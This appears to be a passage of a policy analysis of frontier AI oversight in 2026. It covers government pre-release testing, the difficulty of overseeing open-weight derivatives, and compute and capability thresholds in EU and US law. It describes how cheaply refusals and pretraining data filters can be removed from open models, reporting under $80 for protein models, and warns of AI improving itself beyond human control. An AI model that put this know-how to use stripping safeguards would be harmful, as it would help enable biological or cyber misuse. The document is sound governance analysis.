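In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the US government examine their most advanced models before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process. National security agencies devise a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks. Models that reach a secret threshold become "covered frontier models", and the government then asks participating developers to give it access to them for up to 30 days before offering them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models reach it.

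Participation in the US review is voluntary, and the review can last at most 30 days. A full 30-day review would be only slightly longer than the EU code's minimum of 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days. A bigger staff could run more tests at once, but some steps have to happen in order. For example, testers can't retest a safeguard until the developer has repaired it. The Federation of American Scientists also wants independent research centres to check the agencies' assessments. It considers the cost manageable but accepts that the checks would take additional time.

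The government finalised its testing framework by the beginning of August and has kept it confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". Without such announcements, outsiders cannot count the models that go through the review, let alone judge how thoroughly they are examined.

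Britain's difficulty in September was access to the models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, although it had given American bodies access. ITPro described this as the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. A senior US official said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, because "they're American companies". This seems inconsistent with AISI's access to Astra a few weeks earlier, unless US agencies had already finished reviewing it.

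Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is more than half of a four-week test. The figure matches the gap between the Politico report of 24 September and a Telegraph report of 11 October, so the actual interruption may have been longer. Access in October was too late for pre-deployment testing of the three models launched on 22 September.

In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan was confident about future testing but said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and giving it that power would require legislation.

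Of the ten models counted earlier, four appear to have been released without AISI testing them first. The reported reason in all four cases was a lack of access. There is no public evidence that AISI missed any of the ten because its staff were too busy. It may still have been short of staff, since an overstretched institute could run a brief test on every model and count each one as tested. But releasing fewer models would not have closed the clearest gaps in testing in 2026. For example, AISI would still have lacked access to Mythos 5.1 if it had been Anthropic's only release that year.

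CAISI's troubles are mostly managerial and political. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, became director in April and was pushed out after four days, Axios reported. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will make the centre soften or bury its findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and possibly more money.

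In August Congress began asking why the centre's reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped. When an institute keeps its methods and results secret, other evaluators can't reuse the methods and have to repeat more of the work themselves, so the same number of staff get less done.

Private evaluators depend on the companies they examine. AP points out that developers can limit evaluators' access and stop using them. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo is fairly generous by comparison. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but cannot object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

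### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's two directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who had the letter published the next day. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is mainly about the speed of AI progress. Companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

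The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that Burnham read the directors' main conclusion to a parliamentary committee. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that current safety techniques have serious limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

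In these passages, the shortage of oversight comes from the pace of progress and the weakness of existing methods. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, says that if AI speeds up AI research, capabilities could advance faster than anyone can measure them, assess the risks or test the safeguards. It adds that progress could also slow down. As with the cost of building harder tests, having fewer models would help only if it also slowed the advance of the best ones or freed evaluators to develop better methods.

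Amodei's proposals of 30 November address the pace more directly. He wants Congress to require outside evaluators inside AI companies, and to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train new ones. The waiting period is meant to keep AI from improving itself beyond human control. It could also give evaluators two or three times the executive order's 30 days to examine a model before it helps build its successor, if the developer lets them in at the start.

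## Can anyone oversee the thousands of models derived from open weights?

Nobody could test every derivative individually. In February 2026 the website Hugging Face hosted about 620,000 of them, or more than 6,000 for each of AISI's roughly 100 technical experts. Evaluators can instead test the base models, including how dangerous each one becomes when somebody modifies it. That takes a lot of work per base model, so having fewer base models would help, though having fewer developers would not necessarily mean fewer derivatives.

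### Counting the derivatives

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected the public records of 2,556,240 models on Hugging Face on 3 February 2026. In August 2023 the site had hosted just over 300,000, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). Wei and colleagues used the tags and descriptions that accompany each model to work out which models came from which. After they removed faulty links, they had a network of 685,139 models, of which 61,386 were base models. The others fall into four types:

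| Type | Number | What the maker does | Likely change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 270,177 | Adds small trainable parts to an otherwise unchanged model | Anything from slight to large |
| Fine-tuned | 243,502 | Trains the model's own weights on new data | Anything from slight to large |
| Compressed | 124,908 | Stores the weights less precisely | Usually small |
| Merged | 14,455 | Combines the weights of several models | Hard to predict |

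The last column is a rough guide, not a finding of the study. Some models belong to more than one type, so the rows add up to slightly more than the number of derivatives.

About a fifth of the derivatives are compressed versions. An evaluator who has tested the original would usually learn little from testing these, exact copies, or conversions to another file format. Checking a few compressed versions would be enough, in case compression had damaged a safeguard. The other four-fifths involve training or merging, which can change what a model does. Most of these changes, such as making a model better at one language, are presumably harmless.

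The count leaves out a lot. About 1.8 million of the records had no usable link to another model, either because the developer trained the model from scratch or because nobody recorded its origin. Derivatives that people keep on their own computers don't appear. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights, so Alpaca is a derivative of LLaMA but not of the OpenAI model whose answers it learned from.

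The count also overstates the problem because many of these families descend from models such as BERT and GPT-2, which are years old and far from the frontier.

### Family trees

Base models in the network have about ten derivatives on average, but a few have a huge number and most have hardly any. The largest connected group contains 299,490 models, or 44% of the total.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) had already mapped 1.86 million models on the site. One of its smaller family trees starts from IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 146 derivatives over five generations. Thirteen compressed versions and five fine-tuned versions derive directly from IBM's model. Only two of these eighteen, both fine-tuned, have derivatives of their own. The deepest trees run to nearly 40 generations.

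Laufer and colleagues tested whether models in a family resemble each other by comparing the labels attached to each model, such as its licence, language and task, with more weight given to unusual terms. Models in the same family were much more alike than models picked at random. Surprisingly, two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which suggests that people tend to change models in similar ways.

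This is only mildly encouraging for an overseer, because two models with matching labels can behave very differently when someone asks for help with a weapon. Some of the labels may also match because software fills them in automatically.

The study found that a derivative's model card, the document that describes it, is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The licence changed in 15% of the parent-child pairs, usually towards fewer restrictions and sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. An overseer who relied on these documents would therefore know less about each new generation of models.

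Most recent derivatives are built on Alibaba's Qwen models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading open language models. In its data, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share built on Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. These shares exclude conversions for home computers and derivatives with five or fewer downloads, so they are a better guide to what people use than a count of every uploaded derivative.

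### Which models people download

Downloads are also very uneven. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models together had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Mistral and Nvidia. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are much smaller than frontier models, account for about three-quarters of downloads across all the models that Lambert and Brand track.

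Popular open models are used so much more than obscure derivatives that an evaluator could cover much of the actual use by testing the developers' own versions and a few popular ones by outsiders. *ABLE* (2026) lists a selection of models with what appear to be download counts. Qwen3-0.6B has 8.3 million, while four little-known derivatives of Llama have between 47 and 70 each. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a derivative that Alibaba made from its own base model, has 6.4 million, nearly eight times as many as the base model.

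Download counts are a poor measure of use, however. Automated software can fetch the same file repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one to the count. Download counts are an even worse measure of danger, because somebody who wants a model without safeguards needs only one copy and can modify it in private.

### What a test of the base model says about its derivatives

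Evidence that a base model is dangerous applies to its derivatives more reliably than evidence that it is safe. If evaluators find that a base model can plan a cyber-attack, most of its derivatives probably can too, although heavy compression or narrow retraining may weaken the ability. If they find that it cannot, someone may still be able to train a derivative to do so. A base model's refusal to help is weak evidence that a derivative will refuse, because further training can weaken or remove refusals.

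AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains why other safeguards don't carry over to open-weight models either. Monitoring users, blocking dangerous requests with a separate filter and banning people who misuse a model all require control over access to it. A developer permanently loses that control when it publishes the weights, because it cannot recall the copies.

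In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says her team found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to remove safeguards from several open-weight models. Many open-weight models have few safeguards to begin with. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the most cautious of 52 models refused almost all dangerous questions about biology, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Guerra adds that getting information out of a model is only a small step towards an attack, because an attacker would still have to obtain materials and build, test and release the weapon.

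The sensible response is to test a base model in the worst state that a modifier could plausibly put it in. Evaluators would remove the safeguards, train the model further on relevant material and measure what it can do. One such test gives some evidence about every derivative, including those that nobody has made yet. It isn't conclusive, because evaluators have weeks to look for the worst version, while everybody else has years and steadily improving tools.

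Concentrating on base models also fits how people build derivatives. Wei and colleagues looked at 29,286 models that have both a parent and derivatives of their own. They scored each from −1 (later developers kept building on the parent) to +1 (they switched to the newer model), and the average was −0.53. Most newer models do not displace their parent, so a test of the parent stays useful for some time.

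### Safeguards meant to survive modification

A developer might do better to stop a model from acquiring a dangerous ability in the first place. Developers usually do this by filtering the pretraining data, the huge body of material a model first learns from.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested filtering text related to biological threats out of training data. The filtering accounted for less than 1% of the computing used in training. Restoring the missing knowledge in a model with 6.9 billion parameters took up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens, far more than it takes to undo refusals. Stephen Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

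That now looks too strong. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone with suitable data and the skill to use it could reverse the filtering for less than $100. Filtering may also leave much of the harmful knowledge in the model. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic's experimental models. This reduced the models' advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%.

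Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, tested data filtering on protein language models. These models learn from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot learns from text, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish their weights. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. For some models it used all the data, and for others it removed the data from all viruses or from narrower groups of viruses.

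The filter worked as intended, making predictions about viral proteins worse while hardly changing predictions about other proteins. In the largest model, removing viral proteins lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations by 0.124. Filtering also had a larger effect in larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, this correlation rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but by 0.071 in the filtered ones.

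The team then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins it had left out. This restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might be harder to undo in much larger models.

A biologist could also partly undo the filter by accident. Further training on non-viral data alone closed 63% of the filtered model's original gap in predicting viral mutations on one set of measurements and 33% on another. Some of the filter's effect remained, because an unfiltered model also improved with the same training.

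These numbers warrant caution. The team trained each model only once, used a single design and stopped well short of the training the original version received. Most of the damage from filtering was in one family, the retroviruses. The tests measured predictions about viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. The $80 excludes the cost of finding the data, though most protein data is public. There may also be cheaper ways to undo a filter than the one the team tried. AISI describes filtering as effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also found that excluded knowledge could return quickly in some cases.

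Developers can also try to use pretraining to shape how a model behaves. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* cites an experiment in which adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced a measure of misbehaviour from 45% to 9%. Some of the effect survived the developer's later training, but surviving a deliberate attempt to remove it would be much harder.

Guerra doubts that anyone will ever build safeguards that cannot be removed. She recommends several layers of protection, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data, because their models relied heavily on data from a given virus family to predict that family well. These measures would not require an overseer to examine derived models, but they would help only with biological risks.

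### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how the model works and publishing a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. For most models, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

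Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A start-up then uses about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to fine-tune the whole model on 305 million tokens, the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. To become a provider, the start-up would have to use more than a third of the original training compute, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 16,000 times as much as it used, and would require training the model on more than 5 trillion tokens.

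If the modifier doesn't know and cannot estimate how much computing the original took, the guidelines use a fixed figure instead. The figure is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

The rule sensibly spares hobbyists and small companies from regulation, since a modification on this scale is close to building a new model. But it is a very poor way to find derivatives with weakened safeguards. In the protein experiment, undoing the filter in the largest model took at most 0.4% of the computing used to train it. The Act's rules for general-purpose models would not apply to such a small, specialised model, but the result shows that a dangerous change can take far less than a third of the original computing. Compressing a model needs little or no training, so it would hardly ever reach the threshold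 either.

### How far open models are behind

Open-weight models catch up with the best closed models within months, at least in cyber-attack abilities. AISI compared two leading open-weight models with older closed ones on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

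AISI considers the results on simulated networks weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But the comparison does not show how soon open models will match the jump in ability from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A joint test by AISI and CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, was still significantly below the newest frontier models. Kimi K3 set a new record for open-weight models, according to The Decoder, and it helped with attacks without refusing.

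Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives evaluators some warning. By the time an open model reaches a given level of capability, evaluators have already built tests for that level and run them on closed models. But once the weights are released, the developer cannot fix a safeguard in every copy.

### Would fewer developers mean fewer derivatives?

Suppose ten open base models have 1,000 derivatives each. If nine of the base models disappear and their users all move to the tenth, it will have 10,000 derivatives. An overseer who spent 30 days on each base model and one day on each derivative would need 10,300 days before the change and 10,030 after it, a saving of less than 3%.

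Some users would give up, so the number of derivatives might fall a little. But there is no recent evidence that concentration keeps it down. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose to 69% while the number of models on Hugging Face grew more than eightfold, though that growth had other causes. The number of derivatives seems to depend mainly on whether developers publish weights and how many people want to modify them.

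A single developer can also supply many starting points for derivatives. The Qwen3 family alone has 66 models.

The best reply is that nobody should examine derivatives individually. If the overseer in the example tests only base models, going from ten base models to one cuts the work from 300 days to 30. Evaluators in different countries could share one set of worst-case tests and one list of known weaknesses. Researchers are also developing ways to identify a derivative's parent model from its behaviour, and these would be easier to maintain for a few model families. An overseer could inspect a sample of the remaining derivatives, although a small sample can easily miss a rare but dangerous one.

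This is a good argument for having fewer base models, but much of the benefit is already available. A thorough study of the main Qwen models would cover the base models of most new derivatives without any policy to reduce the number of developers. And the danger from open weights depends largely on the strongest model published. If nine of ten open developers left the market and the strongest stayed, open models would lag closed ones by just as much. That lag would grow only if the strongest developer delayed publishing its weights, which would do some harm to the researchers and companies that rely on open models.

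## Can compute and capability thresholds pick out the models that matter?

A compute threshold can quickly rule out almost every model, but it is a poor guide to which of the rest are dangerous. A capability threshold identifies dangerous models better, but applying it requires testing the model. Laws in the EU, California and New York therefore start with compute, and the two states add a condition about the developer's revenue.

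### Why regulators count computing power

A compute threshold is a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training, above which a rule applies to a model. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and California and New York use 10²⁶. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs at most 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so about 1,000 of them would take a year to reach 10²⁵ at that rate. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and would fall just below the EU's threshold.

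Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best measure available for deciding which models deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate it before training begins, using the model's design and the amount of data. The company that supplies the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. Compute is also hard to fake, because a developer who cuts it to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, whereas a developer can lower a benchmark score without weakening the model.

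Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a 10²⁵ FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, using what they call an optimistic price and leaving out staff and experiments. A high enough threshold therefore does not apply to universities or most start-ups.

The most disputed reason is that compute tracks risk. Models trained with more compute make smaller errors on the data they learn to predict, models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous. Each of these links is loose. In a simple linear model where compute affects risk only through these steps, the correlations multiply. If each were 0.8, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5, and compute would account for only a quarter of the variation in risk. (The 0.8 is an illustration.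 Nobody has measured the last link.)

This is why Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should trigger duties that are fairly cheap or easy to reverse, such as notifying the regulator, testing the model and securing its weights. The test results should then determine which lasting safeguards the developer needs. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, even if no one has shown that they are harmful.

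### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", though its provider can try to show that it does not. The European Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its number of users, and it can change the threshold.

The American laws closely resemble each other. California's text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

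| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶, including fine-tuning | Same as California |
| Duties that depend on compute alone | Notify the Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | Publish basic facts about each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Same as California, but report incidents within 72 hours |
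| Revenue condition for further duties | None | More than $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | Same as California |
| Further duties | None | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments at each release; report to the state on risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the oversight office's costs |

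Suppose a start-up with $100 million in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it offers the model in Europe, it faces the EU's full set of duties, but neither state's law applies. At 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the start-up would also have to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents in both states. It would not need a safety framework until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

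New York amended its RAISE Act to replace a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that firms that only host other companies' models or build products on them are not frontier developers under the amended law.

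Neither state requires outside evaluation of models that cross its threshold. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and disclose how much outsiders were involved in assessing each model. A developer could apparently comply by disclosing that outsiders were barely involved. The thresholds therefore create paperwork for companies, but little extra work for evaluators so far. If a legislature required outside testing of every model above the threshold, evaluators would have more work, and the number of such models would matter a great deal.

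### How many models will cross the line

The most detailed public forecast comes from Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They used 296 models released between 2017 and 2023 from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. The forecast has four steps:

1. They project how much computing power the world will devote to AI. One estimate has it growing 3.4-fold a year and another 6.3-fold. They give the lower figure three times the weight, which makes about 4.1.
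2. They assume that 40% of this computing goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes on running models, experiments and other uses.
3. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In past years about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, and most of the remainder to models in the next factor of ten down. The largest model itself takes between roughly 5% and 50%.
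4. They draw models at random in each size range until the compute for that range runs out, then count how many exceed each threshold. They repeat the whole process 1,000 times.

The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
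| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two columns of forecasts are running totals, which include old models that few people may still use. The last column counts only each year's new models. For a fairer comparison, subtracting the previous year's median from the 2028 median gives about 48 new models above 10²⁵ in 2028 and about 34 above 10²⁶.

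Early counts were close to the forecast, which predicted 23 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2024. Epoch's data showed 24, though Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model to its actual value. By mid-April 2025 the count was about 30, with two models above 10²⁶. If that rate had continued, the count would have reached about 45 by December, the same as the median forecast.

A rougher check for 2026 compares the forecast with the pace of launches. The medians imply about 17 new models above 10²⁶ during the year, and the ten launches counted earlier also work out at about 17 a year. The match is partly a coincidence, because that list covers only three developers and some of the ten, such as the smaller GPT-6 models, may have used less than 10²⁶. Still, the pace of launches gives no reason to think the forecast is far off.

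Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the 90% interval. This check offers limited support because they had used data from the same years to build the model, and some of the intervals were very wide. Their database includes only notable models, so the true totals are probably somewhat higher. On the other hand, some of the models will never be offered in Europe or the United States, and it is unclear whether the EU's rules cover image and video generators.

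Outsiders also have to guess how much compute some models were trained with. Epoch reviewed recent releases from the companies known to have enough chips for very large training runs. Among lesser-known developers, it looked for models whose scores on public tests matched those of models known to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. This second method infers compute from capability, the reverse of what regulators do.

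### Why a fixed threshold fills up

A fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow. The largest released model of 2024 in Kumar and Manning's data, GPT-4o, used an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than four times the EU's threshold. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, it will be nearly 1,000 times the threshold by 2028, and the threshold will cover every model in between. Computing also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which would cut the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run from $7 million in 2024 to less than $2 million in 2028. Epoch AI projects more than 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 and warns that the threshold could become hard to use within a few years.

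A relative threshold moves with the largest model. For example, a regulator could record the size of the largest existing model every three months and cover any new model at least a tenth as large. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would continue to cover 14 to 16 models a year.

Call the year's total training compute *B*. Suppose the largest model takes 16% of it (roughly the middle, on a logarithmic scale, of the 5% to 50% range). Models within a factor of ten of the largest share 90% of the total, and suppose they average 40% of the largest model's size. The number of such models is then:

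0.9*B* / (0.4 × 0.16*B*) ≈ 14

The total *B* cancels out, so ten times as much computing produces models that are ten times larger, but no more of them. The number would rise if the largest model took a smaller share of the total, because more developers could then train something close to its size. With a fixed threshold, *B* does not cancel, because the size needed to qualify stays the same while the available computing keeps growing.

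In the earlier example, one team working without gaps between tests could do 13 four-week tests a year. At that rate, testing 48 models would take nearly four teams, while testing 15 would take just over one. AISI tested about 15 models a year in its first two years. A relative threshold could therefore keep the number of models to test manageable without anyone building fewer models.

The list would stay short partly because models of a given size drop off it as the largest models grow. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. A new model as large as today's biggest would then be exempt, even if today's biggest can help with a cyber-attack. Whether this matters depends, as Kumar and Manning note, on whether danger comes from a model's absolute size or from its position relative to the frontier. For cyber-attacks, absolute size seems to matter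 more, unless defenders have improved in the meantime. A relative threshold also makes planning harder, because a developer can't be sure it will be covered until it knows how large its rivals' models are.

The laws leave room to revise which models they cover. Heim and Koessler read the EU's AI Act as targeting a changing set of models, since it defines systemic risk partly by comparison with the most advanced ones. On that reading, the Commission should raise the threshold as the frontier advances. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

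### Dangerous models below the line, harmless ones above it

OpenAI's o1-mini is an early example of how a compute threshold can miss a capable model. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which the governor vetoed that September. The same month, OpenAI introduced its o1 models, which improve their answers by reasoning at length before replying. The small version, o1-mini, beat many larger frontier models at programming. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, the Carnegie essay that favours regulating large developers, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) consider it almost certain that the bill would not have covered o1-mini.

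Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how much training compute a developer can save in various ways:

- **Distillation.** A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This can cut the compute needed by up to about ten times, so a student could match a 10²⁶ model while staying at the EU's line of 10²⁵.
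- **Expansion.** Instead of starting again, a developer adds parameters to a finished model and continues training, which saves 20% to 76%.
- **More computing at use.** Spending 100 to 1,000 times as much computing on each answer can usually make up for about 100 times less training. In mathematics and programming the possible saving is larger, but so is the cost of each answer.

These estimates are rough because most come from experiments designed for other purposes. But AISI's cyber tests, described earlier, also show that inference compute can matter a lot.

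The New York State Senate's original text also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, whatever its own training compute, but the amended definition leaves this out. Like California's, the amended definition counts fine-tuning and other changes to an existing model, but it does not seem to cover a student model that a developer trains from scratch on another model's answers. If the same company trained both models, regulators would at least know about the company. The harder case is a small firm that distils a rival's model, as the Stanford researchers did on a modest scale with Alpaca.

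Better algorithms have the same effect more slowly. As methods improve, a given amount of compute produces a more capable model. This is a reason to lower a threshold over time, while the growing number of models is a reason to raise it. Specialised biology models are a separate problem because they generally need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for them, but Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is a good guide to their risks.

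Compute has also become harder to count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised leaving out fine-tuning and other later training, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the main run's compute. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put later training at 10% to 20% of the total and expected it to grow. The EU and both states count later training, which now looks like the better choice. Lawmakers also have to decide whether to count the compute that one model uses to write training data for another, or the compute spent on a failed run that the developer restarts from a saved copy.

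Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that developers will exploit such questions to keep models just under the threshold. The state laws give developers little reason to do so, because the duties are light and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. If crossing the threshold meant a month's delay for outside testing, developers would have a much stronger motive to stay below it.

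Catching a harmless model is a less serious error than missing a dangerous one. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind the best models of 2026, but its estimated training compute still puts it above the EU's threshold. Notifying the Commission about a harmless model takes little effort, and the provider can ask for an exemption. But a full test of such a model would take up four weeks that evaluators could have spent on a dangerous one. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for notification and a much higher one for compulsory outside testing.

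### Testing to find out what needs testing

A capability threshold is a rule that applies once a model shows a specified dangerous ability. For example, a law might require extra safeguards for any model that can take over a simulated corporate network without help. Such a rule would apply regardless of a model's size, so it would cover a distilled model with this ability and leave out large models that are bad at hacking.

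Capability thresholds are circular because evaluators have to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. Under the American executive order described earlier, for instance, agencies have to run their classified cyber test on a model before they know whether to ask for a longer review. A capability threshold therefore lets evaluators skip the long examination of a weak model, but not the short one. Heim and Koessler rule out capability tests as a first filter, at least for now, because a first filter has to be easy to measure and available early.

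Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if discovering a dangerous ability imposes legal duties on a company, the company has a reason not to look for one. That would be especially harmful now, because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about these risks. They also point out that dangerous abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts disagree about which test results should cause alarm.

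Basing the duty to test on something other than capability solves much of this problem. Under the EU's Act, a provider must evaluate any model that exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, so it can't avoid the duty by not knowing what the model can do. California's approach is looser. Large developers must define their own capability thresholds, explain how they assess them and apply safeguards based on the results. Two companies can therefore set different thresholds, and a company that sets a high one may never reach it.

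Outside evaluators can also keep the first test short, as AISI does with its automated tests, and go further only if the results look worrying. A short test could miss a dangerous ability, perhaps because of a poor scaffold or a small computing budget. A regulator could also use Epoch's method and look for unusually high scores on public tests among models below the compute threshold. This would cost almost nothing and might have picked out o1-mini, but it would usually identify models only after release.

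### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by having the law apply to companies rather than models. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion (an illustrative figure) on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimated in 2025 that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems.

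They argue that the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology, so lawmakers would need to revise the rule less often. The law would also not have to define a "new" model, which is difficult when developers constantly fine-tune and combine existing ones. Instead, a covered company could regularly report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its systems, including unreleased ones, and how it had tested for them. Regulators could also examine risks that testing a model would not reveal, such as whether a spy on the staff could steal the company's algorithms.

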